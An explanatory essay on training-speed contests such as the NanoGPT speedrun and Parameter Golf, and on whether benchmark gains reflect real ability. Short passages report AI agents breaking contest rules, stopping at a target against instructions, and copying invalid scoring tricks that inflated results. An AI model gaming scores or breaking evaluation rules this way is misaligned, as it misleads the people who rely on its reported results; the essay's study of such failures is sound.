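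The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants can change the model, the optimizer and the code, but they must use the same stream of text. They must also provide enough runs to show that the average loss is at most 3.28, with less than a 1% probability that chance explains the result. A program can therefore qualify even if some of its runs miss the target.

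| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's reproduction |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate and encoding of word positions |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 min | New attention software that handles much longer passages |
| January 16, 2025 | 2.99 min | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| About October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Many small changes |
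| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | Adjustable attention in more layers |
| Mid-2026 | 77.5 s | Changes found by an AI system |

The times from late 2025 onward come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, METR (2026), djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), and BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. BestHub reports that people had reached 79.7 seconds before a system built by the company Recursive cut the time to 77.5 seconds. The total improvement is about 35-fold.

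Much of the speedup came from learning more from each token. By February 2025, the winning program needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, nearly 14 times fewer, while training time had fallen 15-fold. The number of tokens processed per second had therefore risen by only about 10%. The speedrun improved something close to the efficiency Chollet wants to measure, although nobody had asked entrants to use less data.

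METR, an institute that studies what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun by a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors account for roughly the whole 31-fold speedup up to March 2026. The classifications are approximate, because one researcher made them with the help of an AI coding tool, but they suggest that most useful ideas came from research outside the contest. No one had to show afterwards that those methods worked outside the speedrun, because other researchers had already used them.

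As the easy gains ran out, more of the records came from original inventions. Muon was the only one among the first 20 records, compared with a third of later ones. Deep ideas still accounted for a small part of the total speedup, since METR attributes a factor of about 21 to changes it considers shallow or moderate. One of those changes was moving to the newly released FlexAttention library, which cut training time by 30%.

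### Gains that depend on the target or the clock

An entrant gets no credit for lowering the loss below 3.28 unless the run also gets shorter. Entrants therefore usually make the model learn better, then cut training steps until the loss is only just low enough. In the 81.2-second record, for example, a new attention mechanism improved learning enough for djdumpling and two classmates to remove 30 steps, which saved 0.6 seconds. The resulting model is no better at predicting FineWeb text than Karpathy's was in 2024.

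This exchange is legitimate in a race, but it makes the results hard to apply to longer training. A change that helps during the first minute may do nothing in the tenth, and the contest doesn't measure whether a change keeps helping.

The clearest shortcuts were in the timing rules. Until early 2025, the first ten training steps were not timed, to let the software warm up, so the model could learn a little before the clock started. Entrants could also switch on a compiler option that searched for faster code for about 25 minutes before the run. It saved about three seconds on a run of less than three minutes, far less than the time the search would add for anyone training the model only once. The organizers replaced the untimed steps with a warm-up on dummy data and banned the option. The record at the time then rose by just under four seconds, from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

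Closing a loophole can also exclude a useful idea. In January 2025, one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record, by using a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The new tokenizer nearly halved the vocabulary but kept the average token length the same, which saved computation. The organizers found the result interesting but did not count it, because entrants may not change how the text is divided into tokens. Without that rule, entrants could choose a tokenizer that makes each token easier to predict, and a loss of 3.28 would no longer be comparable between entries.

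The speedrun's organizers doubt that all of its techniques will work in larger models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. One example they give is logit softcapping, which limits how strongly a model can favor one token over another. Lowering that limit from 30 to 15 cut the record time by about 5%. But softcapping came from Google's Gemma 2 models, which are larger than the speedrun's, so larger models can use the technique, though the best limit for them may be different.

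AI agents have also treated a target as a stopping point. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents' instructions had told them from the start to keep improving on each new record, but early on the staff had to explain that beating 3,500 steps was not enough. The staff also stepped in when agents broke the speedrun's rules.

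### Muon and the move to larger models

Muon is the best-known method to come out of the speedrun. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. For each layer, the adjustment is a table of numbers (a matrix) that combines many possible directions of change, some much stronger than others. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal, so that a few strong directions don't dominate. It works in four steps:

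1. Average the recent adjustments suggested by the model's errors.
2. Divide the resulting matrix by its overall size, and call the result *X*.
3. Replace *X* with 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*, and do this five times.
4. Use the final *X*, multiplied by the learning rate, to adjust the layer.

Each repetition of the third step changes a direction's strength *s* to 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. After five repetitions, a strength of 0.01 becomes about 0.70 and 0.1 becomes about 0.71, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. An exact calculation would make every strength 1 but would be too slow to be worthwhile. Muon's developers found that the approximation works about as well.

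They report that Muon needs about a third fewer training examples than Adam, the usual choice, and adds less than 2% to the running time. Muon cut the speedrun record by 21% when it was first used. They had worked out many of its details in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, before applying it to text. Muon also draws on Shampoo, the optimizer behind the winning AlgoPerf entry. Related methods therefore did well in two contests with very different rules, which makes it less likely that either result depended on the particular target its contest used.

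The organizers tested the October 2024 version of the whole speedrun program, including Muon, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the original size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This is a better test of transfer than another speed record, because both the model and the measure of quality were different, but it doesn't show how much of the saving came from Muon.

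METR notes that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon. Companies have good reason to test an optimizer before paying for a large training run, so this is strong evidence that Muon works at that scale. It is weaker evidence of how much Muon saves, because nobody trains such a model twice just to compare optimizers.

Controlled comparisons suggest that the saving shrinks as models get larger. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (September 2025), Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer carefully before comparing them. Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, a common version of Adam, at 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The speedrun's model is near the small end of that range, where Muon's advantage is greatest. The study doesn't include models as large as Kimi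 K2, so the advantage at that size could be even smaller or level off.

In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that many recent improvements to nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot, came from the speedrun. By then, nanochat could train a model in about three hours, for $73, that beat the largest version of GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. OpenAI had spent about $43,000 training the original in 2019. Cheaper and faster hardware also contributed to that 600-fold reduction, so it doesn't measure the speedrun's effect alone.

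Nanochat has its own contest to reach GPT-2's score in the least time, and the target has already influenced the design of the models. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, GPT-2 falls between nanochat's 24-layer and 26-layer models in ability. Entrants can train the smaller model for longer than is efficient or stop the larger one early. One suggested setting trains the larger model on about 21% less data than recommended for its size, so that it matches GPT-2. In the documentation's example, the finished model scored 0.2585 against a target of 0.2565.

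## What happened when contests fixed the resources instead?

In the best-documented contest of this kind, entrants made small language models about 14% better at predicting text. They partly improved the models and partly changed how they ran them on the test, which had its own time allowance and few restrictions. Many of the best scores turned out to be errors.

OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest for about six weeks in March and April 2026. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries. BabyLM, which fixes the amount of training text, provides a smaller body of evidence.

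### The rules and the score

Entrants in Parameter Golf had to fit a language model and its training code into 16,000,000 bytes. Training could take up to ten minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, OpenAI's baseline used 15,863,489 bytes, so a larger model would fit only if entrants stored it more compactly.

The score is in bits per byte, the number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. The contest used a fixed set of web pages from FineWeb, the collection also used in the NanoGPT speedrun. The formula is:

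bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p*(*t*) / *B*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the sum covers every token in the test, and *B* is the number of bytes in the text. A token adds 1 bit to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 6.6 bits if the model gave it 0.01. Lower scores are better. A model that gives all 256 possible bytes equal probability scores 8. The baseline scored 1.2244, enough to compress the text to about 15% of its size.

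Because the formula divides by bytes, entrants could change the tokenizer, which the speedrun forbids. In *Parameter Golf*, an analysis of the entries, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report that a token covers about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 bytes with 8,192. A score of 1.22 bits per byte with the small vocabulary is therefore a loss of 2.9 bits per token, and a score of 1.06 with the large one is a loss of 3.9. The model with the large vocabulary is better, although its loss per token is higher.

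### Better models in the same space

By April 30, the best score OpenAI had verified was 1.058, and it later accepted an entry from May 1 that scored 1.057. Unlike the speedrun, the contest had no target at which improvement stopped counting. Entrants who saved space or time usually used the savings to improve the model.

Quantization, which stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits, gave entrants the most space. Sixteen megabytes hold 16 million parameters at 8 bits each, or 21 million at 6 bits, before any further compression. Moving to 6 bits freed about 4 MB, enough for wider layers and two extra ones. Rounding makes a model less accurate, so entrants simulated the rounding during training to let the model adapt. Many also used GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining parameters to compensate each time it rounds some of them. Going down to one bit reduced accuracy by more than the extra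 parameters could recover.

Other entrants improved their models without adding parameters by running some layers repeatedly. In the final design, three of the 11 layers ran three times each, so the model had 17 processing steps but took up no more space. The extra steps slowed training, so the program switched them on only after 35% of the training time had passed.

A better tokenizer also helped. Ordinary tokenizers use separate entries for "the", "The" and "THE". One entrant avoided these duplicates by converting all text to lower case, but the organizers rejected this because it removed information that the model was supposed to predict. They accepted a later tokenizer, CaseOps, which stored words in lower case and marked capitals with special tokens, so a program could recover the original text exactly.

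Some gains came from careful tuning. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* praises an entrant who worked out which earlier improvements mattered, combined them and then adjusted the settings so that a deeper model would train well. Progress slowed as the easy gains ran out. The best score fell by about 0.10 in the first five days, 0.06 over the next month and less than 0.01 in the last eight days.

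The contribution of each technique is harder to measure. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without each one. Entries that used Brotli, a file-compression program, scored 0.149 better on average, but Brotli became popular late, when most entries were already good. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, its apparent benefit disappeared. Most other techniques followed the same pattern, so the averages mainly show which techniques good entries had in common.

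Better scores also did not make the models useful for much else. In *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest, the entrant leon2k2k2k asked the baseline and a model that scored 1.06 to multiply 15 by 13, and neither produced the correct answer, 195.

### Effort moves to the test

The test had its own ten minutes on the same eight processors, and the rules encouraged "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies", according to Mintlify. An entrant could therefore double the available computation by using the test period too.

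The simplest change was to give the model more text before each prediction. The baseline divided the test into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the first token in each block had no earlier text, and the average token had only 512 tokens before it. Entrants moved the block forward 64 tokens at a time and scored only the new ones, so that each had at least 960 tokens before it. This improved the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total improvement, without any change to the model, but it took 16 times as much computation.

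Entrants then began to train models during the test, a method known as test-time training. The final record entry did this in two ways:

1. For each document, it scored a passage, used that passage to adjust a small set of extra parameters, and went on to the next passage. It discarded the adjustments at the end of the document.
2. After scoring a first batch of documents, it trained the main model on them and used the improved model for the rest.

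Ordinary scoring took about 120 seconds of the test period, and test-time training took about 480. Learning from text already read is a real ability, and a person halfway through a novel can also predict its style better than at the start. But one reason to build a 16 MB model is to run it on a small device, which would not have eight H100s for further training.

The size limit also didn't cover tables that a program built in memory during the test. The computation used to develop an entry was unmetered too, so entrants could try different settings in as many training runs as they could afford. Sponsors provided $1 million of computing time to make this fairer. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes being down to the last five dollars before receiving some of that time.

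The contest began without a complete set of rules for the test. Partway through, the community agreed on four conditions:

- A prediction may depend only on earlier tokens.
- The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1.
- The program must score a passage before it learns from it.
- The program must score each token exactly once.

The organizers' decisions mostly follow from these conditions and from the limits on resources.

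| Method | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping blocks of test text | Accepted | The model sees more earlier text but nothing later |
| Training on test text after scoring it | Accepted | Each prediction comes before the model learns the answer |
| Adjusting the rounding with text the model wrote itself | Accepted | It needs no outside text |
| Scoring the test text a second time | Rejected | The program has already learned from that text |
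| Hashed n-gram caches | Rejected | The probabilities are invalid, and the calculation uses the answer |
| Trying thousands of random starting points and reporting only the best | Rejected | It adds hidden computation |

The first condition was easy to break by accident. One program gave the model hints about the next token, but chose each hint by checking whether that token began a new word. resouer (2026) withdrew an entry that scored 0.9300 after another entrant showed that its predictions depended on the tokens it was predicting. The replacement had a claimed score of 1.0046 and also never became a verified record.

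### The n-gram caches

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens earlier. Web pages often contain repeated text, such as menus and cookie notices, so several entrants built these counts during the test and combined them with the language model's predictions. In late March, their scores fell far below the verified record, then about 1.12.

RoyiRa's *Record* (2026) claimed a score of 0.1003 with a model that scored 1.1271 before the test-time methods. The entry met every limit on size and time, but that score would mean compressing the text to an eightieth of its size. Two other entries in the contest's list of submissions (OpenAI, *Pull requests*, 2026) claimed 0.0881 and 0.00000035. The test text is about 151 million bytes long, so the lower score would mean storing all of it in 53 bits, fewer than seven letters need.

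The main error was that the probabilities added up to more than 1. Suppose a text uses only four symbols, and a program gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever symbol comes next. Each symbol then appears to take only 0.15 bits to encode. But the program would have given 0.9 to any of the other three symbols too, so its probabilities add up to 3.6. Dividing each by 3.6 to make them add up to 1 gives 0.25, which is no better than guessing at random, and each symbol then needs 2 bits.

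The caches made this mistake because they used hashing, which saves memory by letting unrelated sequences share a place in a table. Suppose a context has occurred ten times. Because of the sharing, the table may show a count of nine for each of the four symbols, although the true counts add up to ten. A program that divides nine by ten gets a probability of 0.9 for every symbol. It should divide by 36, the total of the counts in the table.

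One entrant had tried to prevent this by looking up the counts for all 1,024 possible tokens, which raised the score in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU* (Idan3011, 2026) from 0.2722 to 0.3922. Idan3011 thought this change removed the part of the gain that came from shared places in the table. But the program still divided the counts by the number of times the context had occurred. *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) divided by the total of the counts instead, and the score rose to 1.5134. The same model scored 1.1474 without the cache, so the cache had made its predictions much worse. Idan3011 had found the same fault independently, agreed that the whole gain was an error and withdrew the entry that day.

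Other entries broke the rule against scoring text twice. *Record* (aamodbhatt, 2026) claimed a score of 0.1181 by going through the test once to build the counts and then scoring some early passages again. The same models averaged 1.1595 in the standard test. An organizer closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the program had learned from in the first.

On March 27, the organizers rejected hashed n-gram caches, including those in entries they had already received, such as Maio's 0.9642 entry. The final record entry later included a corrected n-gram counter, so the idea could still help when applied properly.

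### A smaller error and a leak

Invalid probabilities returned in April, in a form that was harder to notice. Several entrants combined their language models with PPM, an older compression method that predicts each byte from the few before it. Language models predict whole tokens, so the entrants had to divide each token's probability among its bytes. If a token of *n* bytes had probability *p*, they gave each byte *p*^(1/*n*). These multiply back to *p*, so the token's total code length appeared correct.

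But the probabilities of the possible bytes did not add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of two tokens that start with "a" and are two bytes long, and 0.5 to the single byte "b". The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so "a" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and "b" gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

This method also gave PPM credit for easy predictions. In one sentence, the next token was a space followed by "today". The language model predicted the space with near certainty and the word with much less, but the method divided the token's loss equally among its six bytes. PPM then seemed to reduce the loss a lot by predicting the space, which the language model had already predicted just as well.

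*PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, who also wrote the contest history, reports a test of one of these systems. The model scored 1.0834 alone and 1.0324 with PPM under the faulty method. With valid probabilities, adding PPM worsened the score to 1.1214. The claimed gain of 0.051 was nearly as large as the real progress made in the contest's middle month, so it was much easier to believe than a score of 0.1. leon2k2k2k had submitted an entry with the same fault.

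These errors also cast doubt on a main finding of Paudel and Sheshappanavar. They report that combining a model with n-gram predictions was the one technique clearly linked to better scores among strong entries, with a difference of 0.080. They excluded scores below 0.9 as suspicious, but entries with faulty PPM scoring claimed scores between 0.90 and 1.014, and Maio's rejected entry also fell in that range. Part of the difference probably comes from invalid scores that remained in their analysis.

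Some test documents also ended up in the training data. Near the end of the contest, several entrants reported scores as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. Many entrants had copied a script that prepared the training text. The test used the first 50,000 documents in the collection, but the script began the training text after the first 10,000, so 80% of the test documents were also in the training data. Most of these entrants didn't know about the fault. The gain was small, presumably because a 16 MB model that trains for ten minutes can memorise very little.

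### Coding agents copy invalid ideas

Most entrants used AI coding agents. OpenAI reports that agents made experiments easier to run and spread good ideas quickly, but that many entries only slightly changed existing high-scoring ones. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its method and kept developing it.

Notes linked from aamodbhatt's entry, apparently kept by another entrant with the help of Anthropic's Claude, show how this could happen. On March 26, the notes described the two-pass method as likely to be legal and put n-gram work ahead of improving the model's design. The organizers then closed the entry. An agent can easily see from a public list of scores which method to copy, but the list is misleading until someone checks the scores.

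Checking was difficult because hundreds of entries could arrive in a day. OpenAI built an AI tool to flag entries for human review, and entrants wrote their own checking tools. One of these classified AnirudhRahul's corrected rerun as a pure language model with no n-gram cache and recommended accepting it, although the rerun was meant to test such a cache. The tool's report included a warning that it could miss unusual code. The organizers reproduced every record on the official leaderboard themselves, so those scores are much more reliable than the claims in the list of submissions.

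OpenAI also ran a separate track for experimental ideas, where it cared less about the score. Half of the entries on that track's leaderboard still beat the baseline, and the best reached 1.12. A contest can apparently encourage unusual designs without ranking them only by score, but it then has to rely on the organizers' judgement.

### BabyLM and fixed training text

Entrants in BabyLM train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. The contest is closer than Parameter Golf to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency, because it limits the experience a model gets. In Parameter Golf, a faster program could process more text in its ten minutes, so a better score didn't necessarily mean the model had learned more from each word.

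At first, BabyLM didn't limit computation, including the number of times a model could go over its training text. The organizers later limited the number of passes. Without that limit, a team could go over 10 million words 100 times and process a billion words, ten times as many as a team that went over the larger set of 100 million words once. Repetition adds no new text, so the first team's result would still show what a model can learn from 10 million words. But it would be a poor guide to which method learns best, because a team with more computing power could get ahead just by training for longer. Limiting passes makes the comparison fairer, although a team can still use more computation on each pass by training a larger model.

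The NanoGPT Slowrun, which the company Q Labs started in 2025, also fixes the training text but deliberately doesn't limit computation. That suits a developer who has run out of good text but can still buy more processors. Someone who wants to know which method learns best from the same text and computation would need a contest that limits both.

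## When does a higher score stop meaning more ability?

A higher score stops meaning more ability when the extra points come from something else, such as questions the system has already seen or mistakes in the marking. The n-gram caches in Parameter Golf were an extreme case because their whole gain came from an error. More often, part of a gain is real, and a tester needs other evidence to find out how much. Tests with newly written questions suggest that benchmark scores can overstate ability and still rank systems in roughly the right order. The ranking held up well for image classifiers but is less dependable for language models.

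### What construct validity requires

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. A score on school arithmetic problems may be good evidence that a model can do school arithmetic but poor evidence that it can reason logically. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They look for several kinds of evidence:

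- Face validity means that the test looks like a reasonable measure of the ability.
- Content validity means that the questions cover all the important parts of the ability.
- Ecological validity means that the test resembles real use, and predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of different abilities.

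People take the AIME mathematics exam without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still fail with larger numbers, so the exam has poor content validity as a test of calculation.

Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and just over half gave any evidence of validity. These figures involve a lot of judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also shows only how rarely designers check validity, so a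 benchmark they didn't check may still be valid.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant validity in benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. The scoring method, such as multiple choice or marking by another AI model, was about twice as strong a predictor of similar rankings as the ability a benchmark was supposed to measure.

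One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is often the only test of bias that companies report for new models. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks, so a developer may be able to raise a model's BBQ score just by improving its reasoning.

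The results from Desai and colleagues show that a gain on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of a gain in reasoning specifically. They don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, because the researchers didn't remove the effect of overall ability, which raises scores on many tests at once.

### Splitting a gain into its parts

A gain in score can have up to four parts:

gain = general ability + benchmark-specific tuning + leaked test items + scoring error

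Scoring error includes marks given for wrong answers and marks withheld for right ones, so it can be negative. Leaked test items are test questions or answers that were in the system's training data. New questions of the same kind can reveal whether a model has memorized leaked answers, but not whether it has practised that kind of question heavily. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between leaked items and overtraining on the kind of task a benchmark uses.

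A tester can estimate the four parts by repeating the comparison under stricter conditions. In this invented example, a new model scores 20 points higher than an old one on a public benchmark.

| Test | Old model | New model | Gain | Part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 60% | 80% | 20 | |
| The same answers, marked again by experts | 62% | 79% | 17 | Scoring error: 3 |
| New, secret questions of the same kind | 62% | 74% | 12 | Leaked test items: 5 |
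| Different tasks that need the same ability | 55% | 63% | 8 | Tuning: 4 |

The remaining 8 points are the best estimate of the gain in general ability, though each step has a weakness. For example, the new questions may be harder than the old ones, and a point on the different tasks may not be worth the same as a point on the benchmark. The order of the steps also affects how a point is classified. Suppose a model memorized the official answer to a leaked question, and that answer is wrong. The point it gains counts as scoring error if experts re-mark the answers first, but as a leak if the tester replaces the question first.

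Chance also affects every row. With 1,000 questions, it can easily move a score of 75% by nearly three points in either direction, so a tester would need many more questions to measure parts this small.

### New photographs for old classifiers

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked the results by building new test sets the same way as the originals. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and at least ten paid workers judged whether each one showed a given object. Recht and colleagues then chose 10,000 images with about the same selection frequencies (the share of workers who said yes) as the original images.

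Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The drop for the best ImageNet model was equal to about five years of progress in the field. Recht and colleagues divided the change in a model's error rate, *L*, into three gaps:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)]

*S* is the old test set and *S*′ the new one. *D* and *D*′ are the full populations of images that they represent. The three gaps, in order, are:

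- the adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning models on the old test set
- the distribution gap, which comes from differences between the two populations, for example if the new images are harder
- the generalization gap, which comes from chance in the choice of new images.

With 10,000 images, chance could explain about one point. To tell the other two gaps apart, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models were the result of more tuning on the same test, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost more. In fact they lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the relationship was:

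new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images would therefore score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11. The ranking of the models tested hardly changed. This is good evidence that progress on the old test was real, though it doesn't rule out tuning that raised every model's score by the same amount.

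The choice of images changed models' scores by about 14 points. When Recht and colleagues selected the photographs that workers had recognized most consistently, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. When they instead matched how often workers had recognized the original test's photographs, models scored about 12 points lower. Both sets came from the same collection of photographs and had correct labels.

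Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching was biased. When they measured the selection frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Most of the apparent loss of five years' progress therefore came from how the new test was made. To conclude from a lower score on a new test that the old scores were inflated, a tester has to show that the new questions are no harder.

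Other evidence suggests that reusing a test does less harm than many researchers feared. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis that found little evidence of severe overfitting in more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. DAWNBench's fast-trained models also did almost as well as a standard one on new photographs. One possible reason, described in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions. If they mostly get the same images wrong, an engineer choosing among them has little chance to benefit from luck.

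### New arithmetic problems for language models

Language models are more exposed to leaks because they learn from text on the web, where many benchmarks are public. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that they modelled on the popular benchmark GSM8k and kept private. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the answers differed.

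Three checks suggest that the new problems weren't harder than the old GSM8k problems. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models with training data from before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both sets, which is a particularly useful check because nobody could have tuned them for GSM8k.

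Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whatever its size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorized some of it. This relationship accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranking of the drops. Leaked problems therefore probably caused part of the drop, and tuning on similar problems could explain some of the rest.

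Even the inflated scores reflected real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept GSM8k out of the training data for just that model. They suggest that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, the same leak would add many points to a weak model's score but almost none to a strong one's.

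Bean and colleagues consider GSM8k generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although leaks have probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about calling it a test of logical reasoning, because its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### When rankings hold but levels don't

A model's 83% accuracy on the old ImageNet images didn't mean that it would recognize 83% of similar photographs, but the model was still better than one with 78%. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that researchers commonly respond to the reuse of tests by making claims only about how models rank, and no longer about their scores.

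Rankings are reliable if the error affects all systems about equally. The ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same training images by similar methods, but language models have different training data, so leaked test questions may help one model and not another. Suppose model X scores 84% on a public benchmark and model Y scores 80%. If X loses 8 points on new questions and Y loses none, Y is better by 4 points on the new questions.

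A test can also get models' scores roughly right but rank the models incorrectly. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), language models built efficient benchmarks meant to reproduce the results of existing ones. The benchmark with the lowest average error put only 43% of pairs of models in the right order, which is worse than chance. This can happen when models are so similar in ability that small errors change their order.

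Measuring the resources needed to reach a target score requires more than a correct ranking, because the target is an absolute score. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the old images to 90% on the new ones. DAWNBench's target was 93%, so that model would reach it only on the old images. An unintentionally harder target could also change which training method reaches it first, because learning curves can cross.

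Safety decisions also depend on levels. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates. To estimate how often users would meet a harmful answer, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Its failure rate was about twice as high for hate, and hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so the estimated number of failures was about six times as high. This estimate doesn't account for how serious each failure is.

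Rankings that combine several criteria may be harder to protect from tuning. One rule for protecting a test, the Ladder, gives entrants new feedback only when they beat the best score so far, so they learn little about the test from each attempt. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* points out that if people weigh accuracy, safety and cost differently, many more entries can be the best by some ranking, and each of these can bring new feedback. A leaderboard based on a cost frontier may therefore reveal more about its test questions than one with a single score.

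### What happened to SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives a system a reported problem from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the system's solution. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version with 500 tasks that 93 paid developers had screened. It became one of the most cited measures of programming ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the flawed tasks amounted to about 82 of its 500 tasks, or 16.4%. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required a detail that the task never mentioned or checked for behavior unrelated to the reported problem.

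These faults had been there from the start but mattered more as systems improved. Suppose the faulty tests reject every honest solution. A system that solves a quarter of the sound tasks would then score 21%, with about a fifth of its failures caused by faulty tests. For a system that solves 95% of the sound tasks and scores 79%, that share rises to about four-fifths. No system could score above 83.6% through programming ability alone. To score higher, it would have to guess what the faulty tests required or have seen the official solutions.

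Leaks appeared after the benchmark was published. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce official solutions or exact details of some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also cites a study that found leading models reproduced SWE-bench solutions far more often than comparable code from elsewhere. These findings show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points they gained from it.

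OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a benchmark designed to resist leaks, with the code for one group of commercial tasks kept private. Scores then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

These figures still put some limits on how much of the rise was real. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the sound ones could supply at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the later system's 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Even if the later system passed every broken task and the earlier one passed none, the later system got 50.3 points from sound tasks, 27 more than the earlier one. So at least 27 points of the 57-point rise, nearly half, came from sound tasks, although leaks may have helped there too.

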